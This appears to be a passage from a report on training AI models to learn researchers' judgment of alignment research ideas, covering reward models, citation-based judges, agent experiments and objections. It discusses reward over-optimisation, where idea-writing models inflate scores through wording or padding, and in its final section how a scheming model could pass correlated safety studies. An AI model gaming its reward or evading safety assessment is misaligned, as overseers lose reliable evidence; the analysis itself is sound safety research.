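Each rater got a separate reward model, built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B. It reads a request and an idea and produces a score. Training mainly pushes it to put the ideas for each request in the rater's order. To do this, the method first turns the ratings into target probabilities:

target for an idea = exp(rating / *T*) / sum of exp(rating / *T*) over all ideas for that request

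*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a researcher rates three ideas 2, 0 and −1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76. Dividing each by this total gives targets of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The reward model's own scores go through the same formula, and the ranking loss measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the targets:

loss = −Σ target × ln(predicted probability)

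If the reward model scores the three ideas 1, 1 and 0, its probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the loss is 0.90. The lowest possible loss with these targets is 0.52, so training would push the first idea's score above the second's.

Gu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes the targets 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. Almost all the loss then depends on whether the reward model scores the favourite above the others. That suits a system meant to produce one good idea, but it makes little use of which of two disliked ideas the researcher thought was worse.

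The ranking loss depends only on the differences between ratings, so a harsher researcher who rated the same ideas 1, −1 and −2 would produce identical targets. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, keeps the scores close to the actual ratings.

### Training a small model to write ideas

The idea-writing model was Qwen3-8B, which a researcher could run on her own hardware to avoid sending unpublished ideas to a company. It wrote eight ideas for each training request. Reinforcement learning then made it more likely to write ideas like those that scored above the average of the eight. The reward model stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers supplied no more ratings.

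Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it in neutral language. The rewriter removed promotional words such as "revolutionary" and unsupported certainty, but had instructions to keep the scientific content. Without this step, the idea-writing model could raise its score by learning to make its ideas sound better, which is probably easier for a small model than coming up with better ideas.

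An AI judge also scored each original idea from 0 to 4 on five criteria, because plain wording doesn't fix a bad idea. Each point below 4 on any criterion reduced the reward by 0.25.

| Criterion | What the penalty discourages |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Inventing gaps in earlier work, or presenting hoped-for results as findings |
| Novelty | Repackaging published work under a new name |
| Feasibility | Proposing a study that nobody could carry out or evaluate |
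| Significance | Choosing a question whose answer would matter little |
| Coherence | Pairing a question with a method that doesn't address it |

Ideas with broken formatting lost 2 points. Ideas over 2,000 characters also lost points, with the penalty rising steadily to 2 points at 4,000 characters. For example, if the reward model gives an idea 1.5, the judge gives it 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and it is 3,000 characters long, its reward is 1.5 − 1.25 − 1 = −0.75.

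These penalties could outweigh the researcher's taste. The five quality penalties can add up to 5 points, while the two people's ratings span only 4. The AI raters scored taste from 0 to 7, so the same penalties had less effect on those scores.

To see which parts mattered, Gu and colleagues trained versions of Terra's idea-writing model, each with one part removed. Terra then compared each version with the full one on 76 new requests.

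| Part removed | Times Terra preferred the full version, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 |
| Reward model | 51 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 |

Removing the general quality judge hurt performance more than removing the model of Terra's taste. The result for rewriting could easily be due to chance. No person judged any of these versions, so how much each part matters to the two researchers is unknown.

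### Individual and shared taste

Gu and colleagues tested the reward models on 80 requests kept out of the training data. They took pairs of ideas that a researcher had rated differently and counted how often each reward model ranked them in the same order as the researcher had.

| Researcher to predict | Trained on PhD 1's ratings | Trained on PhD 2's ratings | Trained on an AI model's ratings |
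|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Both reward models did far better than guessing on the check proposed at the start, which withholds some verdicts and tests whether the record predicts them. But each researcher's model also predicted the other researcher's verdicts nearly as well. On PhD 1's verdicts, PhD 2's model achieved about nine tenths of the improvement over guessing (50%) that PhD 1's own model did. On PhD 2's verdicts, PhD 1's model achieved about four fifths of the improvement that PhD 2's own model did.

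Even these small gaps may be overestimates, because the team used the same 80 requests to decide which version of each reward model to keep, which favours each model on its own researcher. The published margins of error for comparisons between AI raters were around 3 points either way. If the margins for people were similar, PhD 1's gap of 2 points could be noise, but PhD 2's gap of 5 points probably isn't.

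The low scores in the last column suggest that AI ratings are a poor substitute for a researcher's. The literature summary may also have affected these scores, because only the reward models trained on AI ratings received it as input.

Two features of the experiment may have made the researchers' tastes look more alike than they are. The researchers were apparently colleagues, since Gu et al. describe a pilot with two PhD students from their own lab. The ideas also came from models ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, so many pairs probably contained a strong idea and a weak one. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), which used a similarly mixed set of 50 proposals from nine systems, two experts' scores correlated moderately (0.56). In TASTE, where a single model had written and filtered the proposals, researchers initially agreed barely more often than chance. Much of the shared taste may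 therefore be agreement about which ideas are poor, and individual taste may matter more among the good ones.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the individual part more directly in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. An AI model scored quantum computing proposals on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and a shared model combined the scores into a preference. The method then used 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers to adjust the weights for that researcher and add rules where needed. On ten further comparisons per researcher, the shared model scored 0.680 and the personalised versions 0.693, on a measure that gives more weight to confident choices and requires the right answer whichever proposal comes first. Over all 70 comparisons, this gain amounts to roughly one extra correct answer.

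The average doesn't show how sharply some researchers disagreed. Two of the seven judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five of them, so no shared model could have predicted both researchers' choices on those five. The personalised versions did so on three. Personalisation raised the number of correct predictions from four to eight for one researcher but lowered it from seven to six for the other. Fan and colleagues chose these two researchers to illustrate disagreement, so the two may not be typical.

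GPT-5.5 scored only 0.479 when given the 15 comparisons in its prompt. Much of the difference comes from the shared model, which this method did not use, but the result fits TASTE's finding that models make poor use of one researcher's examples when the examples are only in the prompt.

### Whether the researchers liked the ideas

In the final test, the two researchers compared ideas from their own idea-writing models with ideas from GPT-4.1, after a model had rewritten both in neutral language. PhD 1 preferred their own model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs (63%), and PhD 2 in 17 of 30 (57%).

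With 30 pairs per researcher, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 46% to 78% for PhD 1 and from 39% to 73% for PhD 2. A rater choosing at random would have about a 10% chance of picking the trained model at least 19 times, as PhD 1 did, and almost a 30% chance of picking it at least 17 times, as PhD 2 did. Together, the researchers picked it in 36 of 60 pairs, which is still weak evidence. The AI raters judged 76 pairs each and preferred their own models' ideas in 57% to 68% of them.

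GPT-4.1 was also an old baseline. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote a fifth of the ideas the researchers rated, would have been a much stronger baseline. Outperforming GPT-4.1 with an 8-billion-parameter model is still an achievement, but it doesn't show that a researcher would get better ideas this way than by asking a current model.

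The test also doesn't show that the researchers were responding to their own taste. PhD 1 would have had to compare ideas from their own model with ideas from PhD 2's model, and only the AI raters made that kind of comparison. All three AI raters preferred their own model's ideas, and the other two models' ideas won between 3% and 37% of the comparisons. The two researchers' reward models made such similar predictions that the researchers' results might have been much closer to even.

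Another comparison raises doubts about using a reward model to choose among ideas. Terra preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the original Qwen3-8B in 60 of 76 pairs. The result was the same when the original model wrote eight ideas and the reward model picked the best, so this selection seems to have helped little. The reward model had learned from ideas by five different models, and may be much worse at ranking eight ideas by the same one. An agent would need it to do this when choosing its next project from its own list.

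### When only the predicted score improves

A reward model copies the researcher's judgment imperfectly, so training against it rewards its mistakes as well as its correct judgments. Over-optimisation happens when the predicted score keeps rising but the researcher's opinion of the ideas stops improving or gets worse.

Searching harder for high-scoring ideas makes it more likely that a model will find ones the reward model overrates. Suppose one idea in 100 has a feature that the reward model scores far higher than the researcher would. If a model writes eight ideas and keeps the top-scoring one, the chance that at least one of the eight has this feature is about 8%. If it writes 500, the chance is over 99%. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because each reward makes the feature more common.

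Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits the useful amount of optimisation. Earlier work by Leo Gao and colleagues had shown that real quality first rises as a model moves away from its starting point, then levels off or falls. Aouad and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

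√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. Once *K* passes about ln *M*, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks making things worse. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak improvement closely followed the predicted dependence on *M*. A large reward model supplied the "true" preferences in these experiments, so the formula remains untested on people.

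*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans that satisfied rubrics taken from published papers, with a copy of the original model as the grader. The grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps, scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped rising. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. The grader also rated later plans as more economical, while Claude rated them as less economical. Human experts tended to agree with Claude. They compared the trained model's plans from step 100 with the original model's, and preferred the trained model's overall in 70% of comparisons but found them more feasible in only 36%.

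TIGER's results hint at the same problem. Terra strongly disliked the version trained without the quality judge, which suggests that the reward model alone was easy to exploit. In the published example of an idea before and after training, the predicted score rises from 3.27 to 4.64. The later idea proposes a sharper comparison between two kinds of practice environment, but its description also names ten existing systems and benchmarks, while the earlier one named none. It is unclear from the score whether the sharper comparison or the added names raised it.

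Developers often limit over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving far from its starting point. Gu and colleagues set this penalty to zero and relied on the quality judge and neutral rewriting. That choice may be reasonable, since *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports better plans without the penalty. But fresh ratings from the researcher matter more when there is no penalty. If she rated a few new ideas periodically during training, the developers could stop training when her ratings stopped improving.

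### The hours a senior alignment researcher would need

TIGER's requests ranged from machine learning to law and the life sciences, and safety was at most part of one of its ten subject areas. Two PhD researchers couldn't have been specialists in all ten, so their ratings may partly reflect a general sense of what a well-made idea looks like. A senior alignment researcher would be judging work in her own field, where her opinions might be more distinctive. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so even a perfect reward model would have learned which ideas the researchers liked, and those may not be the ones that would have worked.

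The time she would need can be estimated from TASTE, because its proposals were about as long as TIGER's ideas. Baig and colleagues allowed six minutes to score each proposal, or ten including discussion. At that rate, 2,000 ideas would take about 200 hours to score, or 333 with discussion. At five hours a week, 200 hours of rating would take 40 weeks, and her views might change in that time. If she skimmed each idea for a minute, she would finish in 33 hours, but her ratings would probably be noisier. Longer plans would take much more time. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts had 45 minutes to compare two plans of up to 750 words, and 1,000 such comparisons would take 750 hours.

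The researcher might not need to rate 2,000 ideas. TIGER's 320 training requests, with five ideas each, gave at most 3,200 comparisons. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, using a quarter as many comparisons would lower the limit on improvement by only about 9%. This is a rough guide at best, since the formula doesn't account for how much less accurately a reward model might capture her taste with so few examples from each topic. If the estimate holds, she could rate 500 ideas instead, which would take about 50 hours.

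Rating 50 of them again some weeks later, to measure her own consistency, would add about five hours.

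## Learning from citations, later papers and experimental results

A developer could avoid the cost of collecting experts' ratings by training a model on how often other papers cited a piece of research, what the field published next, or what the experiments found. Researchers produce these records anyway. But the records don't directly contain anyone's judgment, so a model could learn to predict them well and still choose projects that a senior alignment researcher would reject.

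### Citations as preference labels

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as a measure of a research community's judgment. They started with 2.1 million papers published up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same field and period when one had significantly more citations than the other. Without this matching, the labels would mostly have favored older papers and papers from fields that cite more. This method produced 720,341 preference labels without anyone having to rate papers.

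The team used these labels to train a judge, a language model that reads two papers' titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper will have more citations. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes reasoning that leads to right answers more common. In one published example, the judge picks a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation algorithms will stay in use for longer. That is a sensible reason to predict more citations, but it has little to do with whether either paper is right.

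An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the more cited paper whichever one came first, so a judge that flipped coins would score 25%. The version with 30 billion parameters did much better than that even before training:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs like those in training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training data ends | 71.7% | 83.1% |
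| Conference review scores instead of citations | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without any of this training.

The judge never saw the authors' names, but it might have learned to recognise fashionable topics or the work of famous laboratories. To check, Tong and colleagues tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. A judge trained only on computer science papers also improved on physics and mathematics. So the judge learned something more general than which topics are popular.

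Some of its success probably comes from the pairs being easy, since one paper in each had far more citations than the other. *TastyBench* is a harder test. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 that applied reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning and had at least 20 citations each. Leading models from late 2025, without citation training, were poor at predicting which of these papers gained citations fastest over 15 months. No people took the test, and they might have done badly too. One reader argued that peer review separates weak papers from average ones but not good papers from great ones.

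### From a judge to an idea generator

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model to propose research. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several ideas for following it up. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas, for example, an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7.

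Three AI models compared the trained generator's ideas with the original model's on 200 papers and preferred the trained generator's idea for 81.5% of the papers. A generator trained the same way, but with a judge that had learned nothing from citations, still won on 73%. Most of the gain over an even split therefore came from training the generator on preferences the judge model had before learning from citations. Citation data accounted for about a quarter of the gain on these papers and nearly two fifths on papers from later in the year.

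No person compared the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The trained generator also won 54% of its comparisons with GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but those three models were the judges.

### What citations miss about safety

Citation counts depend on a paper's topic, venue and authors, and on whether it introduced a benchmark that others adopted. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a similar model for journal editors, lists these influences and says that comparing papers from the same field and year only partly removes them. It also says the model learned to predict citations, not rigour or novelty.

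The effect of benchmarks on citation counts is a particular problem for alignment. Suppose somebody publishes a large, convenient dataset of instructed lies. Every project that trains a probe on it will cite it, including the projects that the senior researcher in the invented example wants to stop. Her objection to the dataset might get far fewer citations, even if it saved others months of work.

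A paper also collects citations from anyone who finds it useful, whatever their purpose. A technique that makes chatbots both safer and more helpful will interest every company that builds one. A test for a kind of deception that no current model attempts will interest few people until a model attempts it, and by then the test may be urgently needed. Matching papers by field and year doesn't correct for this, because both could be alignment papers from the same month.

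Researchers almost never publish dead ends, so a judge trained on published papers learns to rank projects that worked well enough to write up. An agent needs to recognise projects that won't get that far.

### What researchers published next

A field's later papers show which ideas its researchers thought worth pursuing, and they appear sooner than citations do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared about 11,600 papers that people published between January and August 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals written by agents running on six language models. The team gave the agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in the four areas the papers covered: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

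A language model summarised each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each human paper, the team retrieved the five most similar proposals, and another model checked each part for a match between the paper and any of those proposals. Rarer matches counted for more, with each part weighted by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the fraction of human papers that matched another human paper on that part. In code generation, about 25% of human papers shared a problem with a similar human paper, giving a weight of 2, and about 4% shared an approach, giving a weight of 4.6.

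People don't often duplicate each other's ideas, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among the human papers as the standard. The agents reached 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. This comparison favours the human papers, since each had thousands of others to match while a typical group of agents wrote only 300 proposals. But when the team enlarged some groups to match the number of human papers, the overlap rose only a little.

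Agents came closer on broad directions. In automated research, one group that could read each other's proposals covered most of the tasks and most of the methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of the two. The team concludes that agents can find the directions a community works on but fail to turn them into the concrete approaches it chooses. The figures support this for some models more than for others. These are the results in code generation when the agents had an assigned topic:

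| Part of the idea | Papers matched by another human paper | Papers matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Papers matched by Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.7% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Motivation | 33.2% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Approach | 4.2% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Research plan | 3.6% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few of the problems and almost none of the approaches or plans. Llama 4 Scout and the human papers also matched more problems than approaches. Relative to the human papers, Llama 4 Scout did no worse on approaches than on problems.

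### Did the unmatched proposals deserve more credit?

A proposal that resembles no 2026 paper might be a good idea that everybody overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which was which. Half of each group had a match in the other group.

| Score out of 100 | Human papers | Proposals with a match | Proposals without a match |
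|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 49 | 39 | 38 |
| Presentation | 62 | 59 | 58 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 66 | 61 |
| Expected success | 71 | 54 | 47 |

The reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed least often, which is some evidence that agents are not finding neglected opportunities. This also fits the view that the agents' weakness is in working out an approach, since presentation barely differed.

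Two features of the review may have widened the gap. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the human papers came from AI, so the blinding only partly worked. The human papers also came from finished projects that had gone well enough to publish, while nobody had tried the proposals.

Overlap with later papers was a poor guide to the quality of a model's proposals. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's matched very few, but scored slightly higher than the human papers for soundness and clearly higher for contribution. These comparisons are rough, because the review included about 16 proposals per model. Still, training agents to maximise overlap might produce low-rated proposals like Llama 4 Scout's.

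Even perfect overlap would mean copying a field's habits, including the drift towards appealing or easily tested problems that UK AISI warns about.

### Guessing the missing half of a safety paper

IdeaTaste did not cover alignment, but an experiment posted on LessWrong in July 2026 did something similar with four alignment papers. Claude Opus 4.8 listed each paper's claims and removed all but the main one. Seven models then proposed up to 64 experiments that might have been in the full paper, and Opus 4.8 checked the proposals against the claims it had removed.

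The models' success depended mostly on the paper. Between them, they found all eight missing experiments from *Model Spec Midtraining*, but only two of seven from a paper on conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well until a prompt resembles the bad examples in its training data. The other five concerned inoculation prompting, which asks for bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Three of the models tried again after seeing one of those five results, and together they still missed two of the other four.

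A model that fails to predict an experiment may still have good taste. One model proposed giving the misaligned model to testers who hadn't seen its training data, to see whether they could find what triggered its misaligned behavior. The proposal received no credit because the researchers hadn't done this, but a reviewer might well have asked for it.

The original post said that two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had memorised one of the papers. A commenter pointed out that Haiku came out in October 2025 and the paper in December. The poster admitted using the wrong cutoff dates and explained that the check had only asked models whether they recognised the paper. The weaker models had probably hallucinated recognising it. In a new check, no model could name any of the paper's six authors.

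The commenter thought this was still the wrong test, because a model could remember a paper's findings without remembering its authors, or know the authors from their other work. He doubted that the models had memorised any of the four papers, so the mistake didn't overturn the results. He was more concerned about the small number of papers and samples, and about whether most papers consist of one main finding followed by supporting experiments.

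### Comparing a model's next step with a researcher's

Finished papers leave out most of the decisions that led to them. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) uses records of those decisions. A model sees the steps researchers have taken so far and proposes the next one. Another model compares the proposal with the researchers' actual next step and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it matches on each of three things: the part of the project, the kind of action, and the specific choices.

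This method treats the researchers' step as the right answer even when it was a mistake. In the sessions where Anthropic's researchers took a detour, a model would have lost points for avoiding it. Anthropic's own comparison used a judge with hindsight instead.

*When AI builds itself* reports the models' 64% win rate on those detours in its main text, but gives their 20% win rate at moments when the researcher had chosen well only in a footnote. Pooling the two sets would give roughly 42%, but that doesn't estimate the win rate in ordinary work, because Anthropic decided how many moments of each kind to include. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's step had led but had to guess where the model's would have led.

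### Running what the agents propose

Kanke avoided that guesswork by running the experiments the agents proposed. Of the 415 experiments, 412 produced a result. The AI auditors judged 194 of them sound (valid and carried out as planned), valuable and new. A further review found that only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of.

The agents were much better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. Their top choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets of five, compared with 20% for random picks. However, their top choice was the favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment they wrote down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down the most obvious experiments first, and the first experiment they wrote down was also their top choice in 47% of sets.

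Kanke had no human judgments to compare with the AI auditors' verdicts. The auditors also knew how the experiments had turned out, and among sound experiments they gave higher ranks to those that had met their targets. An agent could therefore rank higher by picking safe, predictable experiments.

Kanke's results show why rewarding an agent whenever its experiment succeeds would be a mistake. The agent set a numerical target before each experiment. Four sets of proposals included a test of whether a model's own mistakes do more harm than random ones of the same size. Three of these tests met their target of a 5 percentage point difference, and the fourth missed its target of 8 points, but the reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis.

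GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. They also set stricter targets and met them in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Rewarding success would therefore have favoured the models with more obvious ideas and easier targets. Half of the sound experiments that missed their targets still gave informative evidence, usually against the hypothesis.

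### A fixed problem with a score

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal avoids adjustable targets by giving every model the same problem and the same target score. A model's multiplier is the best expert's computing time divided by the model's. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, and the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the eight problems to see how much the models depended on it. The models knew a score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts they were compared with could see the score. Both models built their own tests instead. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set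 aside some of its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

Hiding the score made these tasks a little more like fuzzy ones, but they still had correct answers, and the models didn't have to choose the problem. A researcher studying deception may not have even a hidden score to approximate.

Models can also learn from results to predict the outcomes of experiments before anyone runs them, as Chen and colleagues suggested for slow alignment faults. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one, and even the best possible forecast has some error because repeated runs differ. The models' error was about halfway between the errors of these two forecasts. The models had earlier scores from the same project, so it is less clear how well they would do at the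 start of a new direction.

### Knowing when the evidence is enough

Producing results quickly doesn't help an agent that misreads them. In the TasteVal runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they changed nothing, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less basis for telling real improvements from chance.

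The same weakness did more damage on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

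They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, and the authors found their early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. As in IdeaTaste, the agents went wrong after choosing a direction. They tested their hypotheses on small samples that were artificial or picked by hand, found no clear effect, and dropped them. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out all its ideas within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

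The agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each hasty rejection left them with a less ambitious one. David Africa, one of the reviewers, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." In a made-up example, if an agent has three correct hypotheses but its tests are so small that each has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, it will wrongly drop its best hypothesis 70% of the time and all three about 34% of the time (0.7³).

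Nanda's advice to find out quickly whether a direction is doomed could make an agent like this worse. A quick test is useful only if it would probably detect a real effect, and a direction document would need to include that condition.

More feedback didn't solve the problem. The agents had AI reviewers that raised many of the points the human reviewers later made, such as the hand-picked data, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Recognising which criticisms are fatal seems to be a separate skill from listing them.

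Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. But a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, produced most of the same failures.

### Availability, delay and fit to alignment

| Signal | Availability | Delay | What it rewards |
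|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Hundreds of thousands of pairs | A year or more | Work that other researchers find useful or easy to build on |
| Later papers | Thousands per field | Months | Work that resembles what the field already wanted to do |
| Experimental results | As many as the computing budget allows | Minutes to weeks | Whatever the experiment measures |

TASTE uses agreement with experts as its target. Expert judgments are scarcer than citations, later papers or experimental results, but collecting them doesn't require waiting for a project's outcome, because researchers can judge a project before it starts.

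Experimental results seem to be the best of the three signals for alignment because they arrive quickly, include failures, and can contradict views held across the field. But their value depends on how well the experiment measures the outcome of interest. For example, an experiment can quickly show that a probe detects a current model lying to win a game, but it can't show that the probe would catch a more capable model that knows about the probe and is trying to defeat it. Researchers may find that out only after a developer has released such a model, which is too late for the result to be used as a training label.

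A model trained on fast results may not carry its taste over to questions like that. A member of Baig and colleagues' team distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify, and doubts that improvement on one hard-to-verify benchmark easily carries over to others. Carrying taste over from easy-to-verify research to hard-to-verify research may be no easier. Models do well on TasteVal and poorly on TASTE, which also suggests that taste may not carry over, though the two tests differ in many other respects.

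A few alignment research bets are old enough to judge by their results, including the one on sparse autoencoders, which proved disappointing. A judge trained on citations from the years when researchers were enthusiastic about these autoencoders would probably have favoured them, and agents rewarded for matching the next year's papers would have proposed more of them. A developer could give a model only the literature available at that point and ask which experiments would have revealed the problem sooner. But there are few such cases, and someone with good judgment would still have to decide what each one had shown.

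## Objections to capturing judgment in advance

Even if a record captures a researcher's judgment and agents act on it, making the record could be a mistake. Her judgment could be wrong or go out of date, the record could help people build more capable AI as much as safer AI, or later models might acquire the same judgment without it.

### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent sabotages the work. They imagine people and current agents together estimating the probability that the next model is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys that model, which then helps to assess its successor.

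The argument begins with fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. People rarely get some fuzzy tasks wrong, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though they can't state rules for them. They are much less reliable at deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research among the tasks people judge badly. This includes deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing, which is the kind of decision a direction document records.

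Other sciences have survived bad judgment because later results corrected it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to give it up. Alignment researchers can't rely on the same process, because the result that corrects them might be a deployed model causing a catastrophe.

Agents that learn from human verdicts will copy the mistakes in them, and training can also concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose agents make 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch 100 errors and miss 100. If training on their approval then eliminates only the first kind, they catch 10 and miss 90. The number of errors they catch has fallen by 90%, but the number they miss has fallen by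 only 10%. Over-optimising a reward model has a similar effect, except that the reward model adds mistakes of its own.

Errors may also be correlated, because agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and studies share assumptions. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, and ten studies all find that it isn't. Each study would always clear a model that isn't scheming, but has a 20% chance of clearing one that is. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and fail together when it is wrong, they provide only as much evidence as one study, and the chance is about 17%. Even a 1% chance that their errors are linked in this way leaves the probability of scheming at about 0.2%, some 20,000 times the figure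 for independent errors.

Giving every agent the same researcher's direction document would add to the assumptions they already share. In a comment on *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Pfau argues that similar models cannot independently check each other's errors, and that these errors run through the whole research process. He was responding to another researcher's optimistic post about automating alignment research. That researcher replied that people would keep reviewing the important results for some time, and could correct shared errors by changing the agents' prompts. This would work for errors the reviewers can recognise.

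### Evaluating alignment research like other science

Carlsmith had made the best case for optimism a year earlier. He thinks people can evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as they evaluate physics or biology. Researchers in those fields also have to judge whether an experiment was useful and what it means, yet they have made much progress that experts agree on. He credits this progress to experimental feedback and formal methods such as mathematical proof. In his view, how people can check an idea matters, not how much insight it took to produce. Relativity, for example, was a huge conceptual advance, but other physicists could test its predictions.

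He also separates evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and how. When people can't judge an agent's conceptual work directly, they need to know whether agents that do good work where people can check it also do good work where they can't. Experiments can investigate this, so agents that are good at empirical research could help people decide how far to trust the conceptual work. The agents would only have to match top human experts for this plan to work, which makes their research easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's would be.

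In the comments on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgment. The reader had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals. Repeating the experiments would only produce both figures again. The reader suggested that one experiment had instead measured how fast the chemicals leave the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that people could test this explanation once somebody had proposed it. The reader answered that a person can usually check a flaw that an AI points out, but can't check its assurance that nothing is missing.

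Carlsmith didn't think this made alignment special, because developers who want AI to suggest better model designs have the same problem and a financial reason to solve it. But a developer who misses a better design loses some money, while one who misses a flaw in a safety assessment may deploy a dangerous model. Carlsmith acknowledges that the stakes may be lower in other fields, and that a safety case is partly conceptual because it requires combining very different evidence into one estimate of risk. His argument is therefore a better response to the worry about individual experiments than to the worry about ten correlated ones.

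Anthropic gives a narrower reply, that the work of Chen and colleagues' agents was scored with benchmarks rather than by fallible people. Benchmarks remove one source of error, but people still have to choose them, and the agents' best method for one prompt injection benchmark barely worked on another.

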